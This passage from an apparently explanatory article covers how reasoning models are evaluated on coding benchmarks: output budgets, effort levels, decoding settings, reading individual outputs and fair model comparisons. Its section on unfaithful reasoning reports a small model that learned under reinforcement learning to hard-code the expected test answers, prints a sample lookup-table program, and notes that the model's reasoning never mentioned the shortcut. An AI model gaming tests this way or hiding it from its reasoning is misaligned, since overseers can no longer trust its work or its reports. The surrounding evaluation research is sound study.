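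The scores suggest a gradual decline as the trace is shortened. Using half of the trace preserved about three quarters of the average benefit on HumanEval Pro, but only a little over half for Qwen3-32B's own traces. Across the four models and two function-writing benchmarks, the score fell in seven of eight cases. On MBPP Pro, full traces had provided little benefit to begin with, as programs written from them averaged about the same score as programs written without a trace.

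A running model also couldn't follow a rule to stop halfway, because the midpoint is unknown until the trace ends. Two stopping rules based on the text did no better than fixed cuts. Stopping when the trace began to repeat itself removed only 2% to 6% of the reasoning on the function-writing tasks, perhaps because sampling at temperature 0.6 prevents most loops. Stopping soon after the first complete function removed 31% to 46%, but the change in score ranged from −3.0 to +1.3 points, so a model's first full draft is evidently not always the one to submit.

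### A result in which thinking lowered the score

*The Detection–Extraction Gap* (Wang and Zhu, April 2026) reported that reasoning greatly lowered scores on ordinary HumanEval. Qwen3-32B solved 82.9% of the tasks with thinking off and 64.6% with it on, a difference of 30 tasks. The 8-billion-parameter version fell from 74.4% to 64.0%. The 32B model's drop is unlikely to be due to chance, since the p-value is about 0.002 even under the least favourable assumption about how many tasks thinking gained and lost.

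The scores come from the first of four responses at temperature 1.0, which is higher than the 0.6 that Qwen recommends for thinking. The paper doesn't give the token limit for those responses or the rule for extracting the program. A low limit or a faulty extraction script could produce a drop like this one.

Huang and colleagues' results make a real loss of ability unlikely. The same model, with thinking on and its weights reduced to 4 bits, solved 76.5% of HumanEval Pro, where each answer has to include a HumanEval function and a harder function that calls it. A model that could write only 64.6% of the easier functions would probably not score that high.

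Thinking also lowered the 32-billion-parameter model's score in Wang and Zhu's mathematics test, from 91% to 82% on MATH-500. Written reasoning usually helps most in mathematics, so a fault in the set-up may have affected both benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, thinking raised the score slightly, from 79% to 81%. This pattern fits a problem with answer extraction, because a script can extract a letter more easily than a formula or a program, but token limits that differed between benchmarks could also produce it.

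Wang and Zhu offer another explanation, arguing that the model finds a correct approach early and then spoils it by continuing to reason. Their evidence is a method that stops the model partway through its reasoning, draws eight new continuations from that point, and accepts the result if enough of them agree. This raised the thinking score on HumanEval from 64.6% to 78.2%.

But it also raised the score with thinking off, from 82.9% to 90.2%, so some of the improvement probably comes from having more attempts. In part of the work, continuations could also be up to twice as long as the rest of the original response. If the HumanEval continuations had the same allowance, a response cut off by a token limit could finish on the second try, and this would look the same as fixing an error caused by overthinking.

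The drop most likely comes from the generation settings. Rerunning the same 164 tasks at temperature 0.6 with a 32,768-token budget, and counting the responses that contain no finished program, would show how much of the drop remains.

### Output budget and reasoning effort

The output budget rarely matters when an ordinary model writes a short function. Ghoshal and colleagues allowed 512 tokens, which was enough for most programs. But half of Qwen3-32B's reasoning traces on HumanEval Pro were longer than about 3,300 tokens, so with a limit of 512 it would have written hardly any programs. A reasoning model's score therefore depends on the output budget and is incomplete unless the budget is reported with it.

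Reasoning effort influences how much the model writes and is separate from the budget, which cuts the model off. Anthropic's *Effort*, a documentation page that covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, describes five levels: low, medium, high, xhigh and max. These levels guide the model but don't strictly limit tokens. The `max_tokens` parameter sets a hard limit on the reasoning and the reply combined.

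Raising the effort level can lower the score if the token budget stays the same. Suppose a model needs 6,000 tokens for a typical hard task at medium effort and 20,000 at max, and the evaluator leaves the budget at 16,000. At max effort, many responses would run out of tokens before reaching the program. Anthropic therefore advises a large `max_tokens` at the higher effort levels and suggests starting at 64,000 for Claude Opus 5 at xhigh or max.

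Lowering the effort level shortens Claude's reasoning and also reduces the number of tool calls it makes. In long agent tasks, Claude Haiku 5.5 is more likely to stop early or skip a check at low effort. On a benchmark where the model can run its own code, the effort level may therefore affect how often it tests a program before submitting it.

The same effort level can produce different amounts of thinking in different models. Anthropic says this is true of Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Default levels can also differ. Claude Opus 5 defaults to high effort and Claude Opus 5.5 to medium, so a comparison of the two at their default settings compares different effort levels as well as different models.

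A model's default reasoning effort can depend on where it is used. Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* gives xhigh as the default in Claude Code, the company's programming tool, whereas the default for developers who call the model directly is high.

### Where temperature is no longer an option

Several leading models no longer let users choose a temperature. OpenAI tells developers to remove `temperature` and `top_p` from their requests unless reasoning effort is "none", a setting that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, says the change for Claude began with Opus 4.7, which ignores temperature, top-p and top-k. *Day 0 Support*, from a similar service called LiteLLM, lists temperature and top-p among the parameters that Claude Fable 5 doesn't support. Anthropic confirms that Fable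 5 keeps Opus 5's sampling restrictions.

| Model | Can the user set a temperature? | Can the user turn reasoning off? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning off | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5 | No | Yes, at high effort or below |
| Claude Fable 5 | No | No |
| Qwen3-32B, run by the evaluator | Yes | Yes |

Claude Fable 5.1 also reasons on every request and sets the depth itself. According to Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, the interface returns an error if a developer tries to disable thinking or give it a fixed number of tokens. A single response can contain up to 128,000 tokens. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 also think on every request, and the effort setting is the main control.

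Outside evaluators can't choose between greedy decoding and sampling for models like GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, so they can only repeat a request and average the results. They also can't cleanly compare scores with reasoning on and off. The closest substitute is to run the same model on the same tasks at each effort level, but low effort doesn't turn reasoning off, since Claude still thinks about sufficiently hard problems at that level.

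Anthropic recommends such a sweep and says that Claude Fable 5.2 achieves most of its capability gain by high effort, with uneven gains above that. Max is slower and more expensive than xhigh, "often for only a small gain". Anthropic's page doesn't give scores for the levels. Huang and colleagues' truncation test offers a rough numerical parallel from a much smaller model, Qwen3-32B. Its score rose gradually from 72.0% with a quarter of its reasoning trace to 76.8% with all of it, and the last quarter added least.

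More effort can also make a result worse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 originally listed max as the model's best effort level on Vending-Bench, which simulates running a business and does not test coding. A correction two days later changed the best level to high.

Companies have begun to name the effort level when they report coding results. When Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it wrote that the model scored highest among frontier models on FrontierCode, "even at medium effort". FrontierCode, made by Cognition, tests whether models can solve difficult coding tasks to the standard of a high-quality production codebase. The effort level matters because a lead at medium effort probably costs less than the same lead at max, though the number of attempts and the output budget would also matter.

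An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers some of the requests that Fable 5's safety system flags. LiteLLM describes these as cybersecurity and biology requests and, citing Anthropic, puts them at under 5% of sessions. The rate can be far higher on benchmarks. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* shows a fallback rate of 100% on ProgramBench and reports that independent professional testers couldn't readily tell which model had answered.

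When Claude Fable 5.1 refuses a request, the developer can use Anthropic's automatic fallback to another model or have their own software retry the request elsewhere. An evaluator who does neither will probably count the refusal as a failed task, while one who allows the fallback may credit Fable 5.1 with a program that another model wrote.

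## What reading individual outputs shows that pass rates hide

A refusal, a reply that runs out of tokens and a program with a bug all lower a pass rate by the same amount. Somebody has to read what the model wrote to tell them apart. In a case study, a reader closely examines chosen outputs, looking at the prompt, reasoning, program and test results together.

### Six outcomes, two verdicts

A reader can distinguish at least six outcomes that a test script reduces to pass or fail. The `count_vowels` task can produce all of them:

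| Outcome | Example | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong algorithm | The program counts distinct vowels, so "banana" gives 1 | Fail |
| Missed edge case | The program ignores capital letters | Fail |
| Right plan, wrong code | The plan converts the text to lower case, but the code calls `text.lower()` and never stores the result | Fail |
| Right code lost in extraction | The script copies an early draft instead of the final program | Fail |
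| Unfinished reply | The model reaches its output limit while still reasoning | Fail |
| Wrong program, weak tests | The program counts only the letters a and e | Pass |

The last program passes all three assertions, because "banana", the empty string and "Apple" contain no other vowels. It would find none in "kiwi".

These failures have different remedies. A better script recovers a lost program, and a larger output budget may let the model complete an unfinished one, but a wrong algorithm is a failure of the model. Huang and colleagues store an empty solution whenever a trace has no end marker, so an unfinished reply scores the same as a wrong program.

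### A long trace for twelve lines of code

The 7,430-token trace on HumanEval Pro's problem 20, which asks for the two closest numbers in a list, ended in a correct program of 12 lines. Huang and colleagues divided the trace by activity:

| Activity | Tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the task | 1,175 | 16% |
| Selecting a method | 1,496 | 20% |
| Drafting code | 1,541 | 21% |
| Revising code | 2,923 | 39% |
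| Writing out the solution | 84 | 1% |
| Checking the solution | 211 | 3% |

The model wrote the complete function in its trace before it began its answer. Only 211 tokens of the trace came after the function, so stopping there would have shortened the trace by 3%.

Qwen3-32B generated most of the tokens earlier, using about 4,500 to draft and revise code. The breakdown doesn't show whether an earlier draft would have passed, making the later revisions unnecessary. An evaluator could find out by running each complete draft against the tests. The trace is more than twice as long as the model's median on this benchmark, so it isn't typical.

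### What models do in their traces

To describe traces in general, Huang and colleagues sorted segments of text into six categories. They developed the categories on 48 traces and then applied them to 104 others, half from code generation and half from bug fixing:

| Category | What the text does | Code generation | Bug fixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensemaking | Restates or clarifies the task | 17.1% | Part of the other 12.0% |
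| Diagnosis and localization | Explains a failure or finds the faulty code | 0% | 46.1% |
| Strategy formation | Chooses an implementation or repair | 43.0% | 37.1% |
| Verification | Checks a proposed answer | 34.3% | 4.8% |
| Revision and repair | Changes an idea or draft after finding a problem | Part of the other 5.6% | Part of the other 12.0% |
| Closure | Declares the answer ready | Part of the other 5.6% | Part of the other 12.0% |

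In code generation, the models tended to alternate between planning and checking. When they moved from checking to another activity, they returned to planning 60% of the time. In bug fixing, they alternated between diagnosis and planning instead, so two traces of equal length can contain quite different work.

Part of the contrast comes from the tasks. The function-writing prompts contain no failing program, so the models had nothing to diagnose. The bug-fixing prompts often contain a failing test, which the models used more to find the bug than to check the fix.

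Yin, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Patterns for Efficient AI Coding*, also found that the two kinds of task produce different traces. They used eight categories to analyze 3,376 traces from DeepSeek-R1 and a small model distilled from it. Code generation traces moved from design to implementation, while debugging traces cycled through evidence, a fix and another check. Checking seems more prominent here than the 4.8% in the table would suggest. Yin and colleagues count debugging as part of verification, while Huang and colleagues give diagnosis its own category. This may explain some of the difference, and it means that percentages from the two schemes aren't comparable.

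Both samples also leave out revealing cases. Huang and colleagues excluded traces of over 3,000 tokens to keep the reading manageable. This limit excludes problem 20 and, given the median length, probably more than half of Qwen3-32B's traces on HumanEval Pro. Revising code took 39% of the tokens in problem 20, but revision and closure together made up only 5.6% of the code-generation segments. Tokens and segments are different units, but the gap is wide enough to suspect that long traces contain more revision than short ones. Yin and colleagues regenerated incomplete responses until they got complete ones, so endless loops were very unlikely to appear in their data.

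The labels themselves are uncertain. Two readers labelled all 3,943 segments in the main sample of Huang and colleagues independently and agreed on 68.6% of them. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here it was 0.57. Since the readers agreed on 68.6% of cases, this implies they would have agreed on about 27% by chance: (0.686 − 0.27)/(1 − 0.27) ≈ 0.57. A third reader then helped settle the disagreements. At this level of agreement, a difference as large as 46% against zero is reliable, but a difference of a few points between two categories could come from how the readers drew the boundary between them.

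### The same plan in two models

Reading can also show why a plan that works for one model fails for another. Jin and colleagues gave the same structured plans, written by GPT-5-Mini, to a smaller and a larger model from the same family. On four Python benchmarks, they found 174 cases in which only one of the two passed:

| Pair | Only the larger passed | Only the smaller passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-5 | 46 | 14 |
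| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7B and 32B | 50 | 23 |
| Qwen3-Coder, 30B and 480B | 21 | 20 |

One of these tasks, HumanEval problem 90, asks for the second-smallest element of a list, or `None` if there isn't one. A correct program might look like this:

```python
def next_smallest(lst):
    smallest = second = float("inf")
    for x in lst:
        if x < smallest:
            smallest, second = x, smallest
        elif smallest < x < second:
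            second = x
    if second == float("inf"):
        return None
    return second
```

Both models had a plan that included handling the edge case. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B included the final check for infinity, but the 7B model left it out. Without that check, the program above returns infinity for the list `[1, 1]`, even though its main loop is correct.

In another task, GPT-3.5 and GPT-5 had to write code that inserts an element into a sorted list. The plan was to shift the later elements to the right. GPT-3.5's code did this without first making the list longer, so it crashed when it wrote past the end. GPT-5's code added an empty slot at the end before shifting the elements.

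Jin and colleagues read all 174 cases and sorted the errors by type. The percentages are shares of each column:

| Error | Smaller model failed | Larger model failed |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong type, index or boundary | 71 (60%) | 36 (65%) |
| Sound reasoning, faulty code | 32 (27%) | 5 (9%) |
| Incomplete logic | 10 (8%) | 12 (22%) |
| Other | 6 (5%) | 2 (4%) |

The columns add up to 119 and 55, compared with 117 and 57 in the count by pair, so two cases seem to have moved from one column to the other between the paper's tables. Boundary errors made up about the same share of failures for small and larger models. Jin and colleagues take the 71 boundary errors as evidence that small models handle boundaries poorly, but small models also failed more often overall. The difference is clearer in the second row, where small models more often had a sound plan and then wrote code with a missing import,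 an inconsistent variable name or the wrong function signature.

Larger models made such mistakes too. On a task about multiplying fractions, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B used `math.gcd` to simplify them but did not import `math`, so its program crashed. The 7B model imported the function it needed and passed. Jin and colleagues present this as a large model over-elaborating its solution at the expense of working code. One missing line is weak evidence for that explanation, since the same model might include the import on its next attempt.

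They also suggest that very large models over-interpret plans, citing MBPP, where the smaller Qwen3-Coder won nine of the 14 cases. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 42% of the time, and the two models were nearly tied across all four benchmarks.

### Good reasoning with bad code, and the reverse

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are They All Good?*, judged the reasoning separately from the program. They ran DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and OpenAI's o1 on 230 Python functions from CoderEval and 111 requests for new features from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real issues in open-source projects. This produced 1,023 pairs of reasoning and code:

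| | Code passed | Code failed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning judged correct | 185 | 56 |
| Reasoning judged faulty | 25 | 757 |

Correct reasoning led to failing code in 56 of 241 cases, or 23%. The paper's text gives this rate as 18.5%, which doesn't match its table. Of the 210 passing programs, 25, or 11.9%, came after faulty reasoning.

The 23% combines two very different rates. Correct reasoning led to failing code in 12 of 182 cases (7%) on CoderEval, but in 44 of 59 (75%) on the feature requests. A new feature may require coordinated changes in several files, so there are many places to make a mistake even when the plan is sound.

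For the programs that failed, Zhang and colleagues attributed 53.6% of the problems to task descriptions that lacked necessary context or left details unclear, and 40.1% to the reasoning itself. In 59.7% of the reasoning problems, the model overlooked an unstated requirement, such as a boundary case or an exception. In another 35.8%, it misread something the prompt stated, and most of the rest came from poor planning.

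In one example, a function had to remove trailing path separators from strings. The model's code removed all of them, but the tests expected it to remove only one per string. The docstring allows either reading, and a competent programmer could have made the same choice, so this failure is not evidence of faulty reasoning.

Another example shows how hard the categories are to apply. A function had to create any missing directories and then write a configuration file, but the model's plan left out the first step. The researchers list this as a missed *implicit* requirement, even though it is explicit in the prompt.

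A bigger difficulty is that the readers knew which programs had failed. They also had the error messages and reference solutions. For DeepSeek-R1 on CoderEval, they judged the reasoning correct for all 70 passing programs and faulty for all 160 failing ones. The test results probably influenced these judgments, though the model may really be that consistent. The kappa of 0.82 between two groups of experts doesn't remove this doubt, because both groups saw the same results.

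Zhang and colleagues also tested their diagnoses by describing the fault to the model in detail, asking it to repair its reasoning, and checking whether the new code passed. On CoderEval, the published rates correspond to 10 repaired tasks for DeepSeek-R1, 17 for Gemini and nine for o1, out of roughly 50 to 60 internal faults for each model. Either describing the fault was seldom enough to correct it, or the fault the readers named was often not the only one.

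### Programs that pass and are wrong

All of these studies rely on the tests to decide which programs are correct. In 2023, Liu, Xia and colleagues, in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, showed how often HumanEval's tests let mistakes through. On problem 58, which asks for the sorted common elements of two lists, ChatGPT wrote a program that ended in roughly this way:

```python
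common.sort()
return list(set(common))
```

A Python set doesn't keep its elements in sorted order, so the last line can undo the sorting. With small numbers such as 2, 3 and 4, the order usually happens to be right, and the program passed every original test. With 1, 6 and 8, it typically returns `[8, 1, 6]`.

To catch such errors, Liu and colleagues built EvalPlus. ChatGPT writes about 30 test inputs per task, and EvalPlus then makes many more by altering them, for example by repeating an element of a list or adding 1 to a number. It runs the model's program and a reference solution on every input and compares the results. The added inputs raised the average number of tests per HumanEval task from 9.6 to 764.

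On the new tests, GPT-4's score with greedy decoding fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, so 20 of the 145 programs that had passed the original tests were wrong. Some rankings also changed. Phind-CodeLlama, an open model, was three tasks behind ChatGPT on the original tests and six ahead on the new ones.

Liu and colleagues found that 18 of the 164 reference solutions were faulty, including a date checker that rejected 31 December because it was missing a pair of brackets. They rewrote and tested all the solutions before using them, since an error in a reference solution would make a correct program look wrong.

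Tests in more realistic benchmarks also pass incorrect code. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a manual check of 251 code changes that a GPT-4 agent produced for SWE-bench, in which 12.75% were wrong but passed the tests. A second check of three systems found that on average 7.8% of passing changes were incorrect. According to *SWE-ABS* (2026), this happens because some tests never run the changed code and others run it without checking the behaviour that matters. Its remedy is to generate plausible but wrong changes and then write tests that reject them.

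### A right answer from a wrong step

A reader who looks at one output may also misjudge what the model can do. Song and colleagues give an example from the GSM8K arithmetic problems. Manny pays $60 for 10 karate classes, and his parents won't sign him up again if the cost comes to more than $10 per class. The task is to find how many classes he can miss. He has to attend at least 60/10 = 6, so he can miss four.

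In an example from Song and colleagues, Qwen2-7B correctly answered 4 with greedy decoding, but 89% of its 128 sampled answers were wrong, including 1, 9, 10 and 16. They use the example to argue that sampling can harm reasoning.

The greedy answer relies on faulty reasoning. The model divided $60 by 10 classes to get $6 per class, then subtracted that 6 from 10 to get four classes. It mixed up dollars and classes, and reached the right number only because the price limit and the number of classes are both 10. With 12 classes, the correct answer would be 12 − 6 = 6, but the model's method would give $5 per class, and subtracting 5 from either 10 or 12 gives a wrong answer.

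About one sample in nine was right. At that rate, the chance of seeing at least one right answer is 44% with five independent samples and 90% with 20. Someone who read only one output couldn't know this rate, or whether the correct samples used sound steps. They would conclude that the model could solve the problem if they checked only the final number in the greedy output, and most likely that it couldn't if they read one sampled output.

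Song and colleagues also chose this problem because it showed a striking contrast. Anyone searching 128 samples of each of 1,319 problems will find a vivid example of almost anything, so the example can show how a failure happens but not how common it is.

### What the reasoning text may leave out

Even a complete and coherent trace need not show why a model wrote a particular program. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) studied a small model, Gemma3-4B, that learned through reinforcement learning to pass tests it could see. After ordinary training, it often wrote a table of the expected answers instead of solving the task. For `count_vowels`, such a program would be:

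```python
return {"banana": 3, "": 0, "Apple": 2}[text]
```

The reasoning before these programs contained general remarks about debugging and didn't mention the table. With three other training methods, the reasoning mentioned the table more often, but the model kept using the shortcut. Here the shortcut is visible in the code, so a reader who checks the program against the trace will notice it. A false explanation of an ordinary-looking program would be much harder to spot.

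The same caution applies to the behaviour categories. A segment labelled "verification" contains text that checks an answer, but Huang and colleagues point out that the model's computation may not have depended on the check. One way to test this is to change or remove the segment and see whether the program changes.

Some models' full reasoning traces aren't available. *A Study on Thinking Patterns of Large Reasoning Models in Code Generation* (Halim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) left out OpenAI's o-series for this reason. Zhang and colleagues included o1, so the reasoning they judged for that model was probably a summary or an explanation in the reply.

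Readers who know which model wrote a program may also judge it by their expectations, calling an odd step sophisticated if it came from GPT-5 but confused if it came from a 7B model. Removing the model's name helps only partly, because models have recognisable habits. In the 1,150 traces that Halim and colleagues read, Qwen3 models tended to revisit earlier steps, while a 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 moved straight from requirements to code.

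### How to choose and read the outputs

A sound case study starts from a difference that needs explaining. For example, two Qwen3-Coder models' scores on BigCodeBench-Hard fell sharply when Jin and colleagues told them to think step by step. The drop could come from false steps in the reasoning or from a faulty extraction script.

The first step is to generate perhaps ten samples per task with each prompt and keep the tasks whose pass rates clearly differ. Single runs often differ by chance, so a reader who relied on them would often look for a cause that doesn't exist.

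The evaluator draws a random sample of the tasks on which the prompts disagree, including both gains and losses, and publishes the list. The sample should also include a few tasks on which the prompts agree, since two programs that pass weak tests may both be wrong. A sample of 20 tasks gives only a rough estimate, but it is enough to distinguish a common cause from a rare one. If extraction explains ten of the 20, the 95% interval for its true share is about 27% to 73%.

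Readers then go through several samples for each task without knowing which model wrote them or whether they passed the tests. They will notice which replies contain reasoning, but they can judge each program before reading the reasoning.

They also need a written scheme, with definitions and examples, developed on other outputs. The six outcomes at the start of this section would do as a first version. The scheme should include a category for outputs that fit no other. Halim and colleagues set aside traces that fit no category while testing their scheme, and ended up adding one for checks of coding style, which brought the total to 15.

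At least two people should label every output independently and report their agreement from before any discussion. Halim and colleagues did this for 425 traces and reached a kappa of 0.71. If a model does the labelling, people should label a random subset of the sample for comparison. In the study by Yin and colleagues, which used model labelling, the kappa between people and models was 0.82.

Finally, the evaluator should test the diagnosis by changing the supposed cause. For the missing `math` import, the evaluator can add the line and run the program again. For the Qwen3-Coder models, a reader can copy the final program out of each failed reply by hand and rerun the tests. If most of those programs pass, the extraction script caused the drop.

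## What counts as a fair comparison between models

Song and colleagues found that which of two models did better on HumanEval depended on whether they used greedy decoding or sampling. With greedy decoding, Llama-3-8B solved 58.5% of the tasks and Yi-1.5-6B solved 48.2%. With sampling, Llama averaged 31.8% and Yi 35.7%.

Chance doesn't easily explain either gap. The sampled gap, averaged over 128 runs, has a standard error of about half a point, at least on these 164 tasks. The greedy gap of 17 tasks is significant by the exact McNemar test if the two models' outcomes differ on no more than about 65 tasks. This pair is one of four that change order, out of the 36 possible pairs among the nine models in the study.

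The gap can grow further when a table sets one model's greedy score against the other's sampled score:

| | Yi, greedy (48.2) | Yi, sampled (35.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, greedy (58.5) | Llama ahead by 10.3 | Llama ahead by 22.8 |
| Llama, sampled (31.8) | Yi ahead by 16.4 | Yi ahead by 3.9 |

More than half of the 22.8 points is the drop in Yi's score from sampling, which is unrelated to Llama. Using one decoding rule for both models keeps that drop from being counted as a difference between them, but a different model still scores higher in each of the two matched comparisons. "Equal settings" therefore needs a more exact definition, and evaluators use at least four.

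### Four meanings of equal settings

A fair comparison usually means that every model gets the same prompt, decoding rule, output limit and number of attempts. *Talking to Itself While Coding* (2026), a study of how comments affect generated code, tested 14 models this way, from Qwen3-8B to Grok-4.1-Fast. Each wrote one program per task at temperature 0, with a limit of 4,096 tokens. Identical settings suit this study because it varied the prompt within each model, and any other change could also explain the result.

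Identical settings are less well suited to ranking the 14 models, because the same value can restrict one model and not another. For example, an output limit that is high enough for an ordinary model can cut off a reasoning model before it starts writing the program. Temperature 0 also affects models unevenly, since several makers advise against it for reasoning models. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) nevertheless used greedy decoding for GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and three open models of about 7 billion parameters, to compare reasoning models with the others "under identical evaluation conditions".

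It can also be impossible to test every model with the same settings. *VeriInteresting* (2026), which tested models on the hardware language Verilog, used a temperature of 0.6 except where a commercial interface did not let users set it. In those cases it used the provider's default and marked the setting as not user-configurable, so readers can at least see where the conditions differed.

In a second sense, a comparison is fair if each model runs with the settings its maker recommends. Many open models come with a file of default sampling values, and *Verifiers in the Loop* (2026), a study of translating code between languages, used these values unchanged for every model. Evaluators then don't have to tune anything, and the results come close to what users get. But some makers put more effort into their defaults than others, and a maker could publish settings it chose because they did well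 on the benchmark.

Official recommendations for model settings also have gaps. In *Evaluation is All You Need*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) followed the official recommendations for 20 reasoning models. Where a model had none, they used those for its base model, and if those were missing too, they used their software's defaults. For QwQ-32B, the recommendations gave no output limit and only ranges for top-k (20 to 40) and the presence penalty (0 to 2), so they chose 30 and 1. Another team could have followed the same recommendations and run a noticeably different test.

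In the third meaning, a comparison is fair if each model uses its best settings after equal tuning. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend this approach, with temperature and top-p tuned separately for each model and then held fixed across tasks. Tuning can matter a good deal for code. *COMPAS* (2026), which presents a method for searching over prompts and decoding settings together, reports scores on 880 programming problems of 64.3% with the best prompt alone, 64.9% with the best decoding settings alone, and 72.2% with the best combination. Some of that last gain may be due to chance, since trying more combinations makes a high score by luck more likely.

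The main hazard of tuning is that the best of several noisy scores tends to overstate how good a model is. Suppose ten settings are equally good and each score has a standard error of 2.5 points from sampling. The highest of the ten scores will exceed the true value by about 3.8 points on average, so a model that got ten trials would seem to beat an equally good model that got one. Each model should therefore get the same number of trials, and the final scores should come from tasks that weren't used to choose the settings.

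*COMPAS* also reports that tuning is specific to the model. The same update to the prompt and decoding raised DeepSeek-V3 from 76.3% to 77.2% and lowered DeepSeek-V3.2 from 74.0% to 72.1%. The claim is plausible, but these differences are weak evidence for it. All four scores are consistent with a set of 219 tasks, a quarter of the 876 records behind them, so the gain would be two tasks and the loss four. Even if the update made DeepSeek-V3.2 fail four tasks it had solved before and solve no new ones, the p-value for the drop would be 0.125.

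Finally, evaluators can give each model the same limit on tokens, money or time. This lets a cheap model make several attempts while an expensive one makes a single long attempt. Princeton HAL's *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, a leaderboard for software repair, shows the tokens each system used and lets readers change the price per token. This is useful because prices fall, so models that tie at equal cost one month may not tie the next. Token counts don't change with prices, but a large model uses more computation per token. Evaluators must also decide how to choose among a model's several attempts.

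### An ordinary model against one that loops

The same two models can rank in opposite orders depending on which of the four meanings of "fair" is used. Suppose an ordinary model writes 300 tokens per task. With sampling, it always solves 55% of the tasks, has an even chance of solving each task in another 30%, and never solves the rest, so it averages 70%. Suppose it also scores 70% with greedy decoding.

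The other model in this hypothetical comparison is a reasoning model that solves 80% of the tasks on which it finishes. Under greedy decoding, it gets stuck in a loop on a quarter of all tasks, so it solves 60% overall. At its recommended temperature of 0.6, it loops on only 2% and solves about 78% overall, writing an average of 4,000 tokens per task.

| Meaning of "equal" | Settings | Ordinary model | Reasoning model |
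|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | Greedy, 512 tokens | 70 | about 0 |
| Identical | Greedy, 32,768 tokens | 70 | 60 |
| Identical | T = 0.6, 32,768 tokens | 70 | 78 |
| Recommended | Each maker's advice | 70 | 78 |
| Best after equal tuning | Ten trials each, scored on new tasks | 71 | 79 |
| Equal cost, with tests to choose by | 13 attempts against one | 85 | 78 |
| Equal cost, with no way to choose | 13 attempts against one | 70 | 78 |

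Either model can come out ahead under identical settings, depending on which settings the evaluator picks. Greedy decoding also makes the reasoning model use more tokens, about 11,000 per task on average, nearly three times as many as with sampling, because the looping replies run until they reach the token limit.

At equal cost, the result depends on whether someone can tell which programs work. On tasks the ordinary model solves half the time, 13 attempts almost always include at least one working program. Good tests can find it, which raises the model's score to 85%. Without tests, the user has to pick an attempt at random, and the score returns to 70%.

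Real models have changed rank between greedy decoding and sampling. In Jiang and colleagues' mathematics results, a trained version of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 3 points higher than DeepSeek's distilled reasoning model of the same size under greedy decoding, but more than 13 points lower with sampling. However, the greedy runs also had a smaller output budget.

The second meaning seems the best default for choosing between different kinds of model, with the cost reported beside the score. It tests each model as people would use it, and it leaves the evaluator fewer choices than tuning does. Identical settings are still the right choice for testing a new prompt on one model, or for comparing models that all work normally under those settings.

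### Inequalities that published tables hide

Models in the same table of scores were often tested with different prompts, even though the table suggests that only the model changed. OpenAI reported in March 2023 that GPT-4 solved 67% of HumanEval. By the end of May, an independent tester had measured about 73%, and other people had reported around 85% with their own prompts. Liu and colleagues got 88.4% with greedy decoding that same year.

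The tester who got 73% suggested that the difference from OpenAI's score came from a slightly better prompt or from OpenAI using a temperature other than 0. Nobody outside the company could tell which was right. GPT-4's scores of 67% and 85% differ by about 29 tasks, so another model that solved 75% could appear 8 points ahead of GPT-4 or 10 points behind, depending on which score its developers copied.

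GPT-3.5's score varied even more, reportedly rising from under 50% to 74% when a programmer sent the tasks through a text-completion interface instead of the usual chat interface. The tester had also tuned prompts until the scores roughly matched published ones. Matching published scores is a sensible check on the set-up, but it means that models whose makers had published high scores get the most tuning.

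Decoding rules also differ within single tables, such as the one by Yu and colleagues, which mixes greedy decoding with sampling. Hochlehnert and colleagues collected the settings published for 21 open reasoning models on AIME 2024, a mathematics benchmark. Temperatures ranged from 0 to 0.7, output limits from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens, and the number of runs from one to 64. They found no settings for one model.

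The number of attempts has caused the most public disputes. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) announced a model in February that could reason "for seconds to minutes". According to Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy*, the model's 93.3% on the mathematics contest AIME 2025 came from making 64 attempts at each problem and taking the most common answer. An OpenAI employee objected to comparing this score with the 86.6% that o3-mini achieved at high effort. Grok 3 scored 77.3% with a single attempt, so taking the most common of 64 answers turned a deficit of 9.3 points into a lead of 6.7.

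*Grok 3 Scales Up* covers the same launch, which also included results on LiveCodeBench, and describes the computation behind the reasoning models' scores as "large but unspecified". This kind of vote works for math contest problems because correct answers are the same number, but it doesn't carry over directly to code because two correct programs rarely have the same text. An evaluator would have to run the programs and group them by output, or choose among them by some other rule.

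A more recent case does involve programming. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), which announced a model family in July, includes a table row for Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of complex command-line work. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8% and the best rival scored 88%. The same row lists 91.9% for Sol Ultra, a setting that by default coordinates four agents working in parallel. Comparing each company's highest score increases OpenAI's lead from 0.8 to 3.9 points.

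OpenAI labels Ultra and prints both of its own scores, so an attentive reader can make the narrower comparison. The table doesn't show what the four agents cost, although the announcement says that Ultra uses more tokens. The difference is clearer in xAI's prices. Scientific American reports that on a test of general knowledge, Grok 4 scored 25.4% alone, 38.6% with tools and 44.4% in its multi-agent version, Heavy. A subscription to Heavy cost $300 a month, compared with $30 for the regular version.

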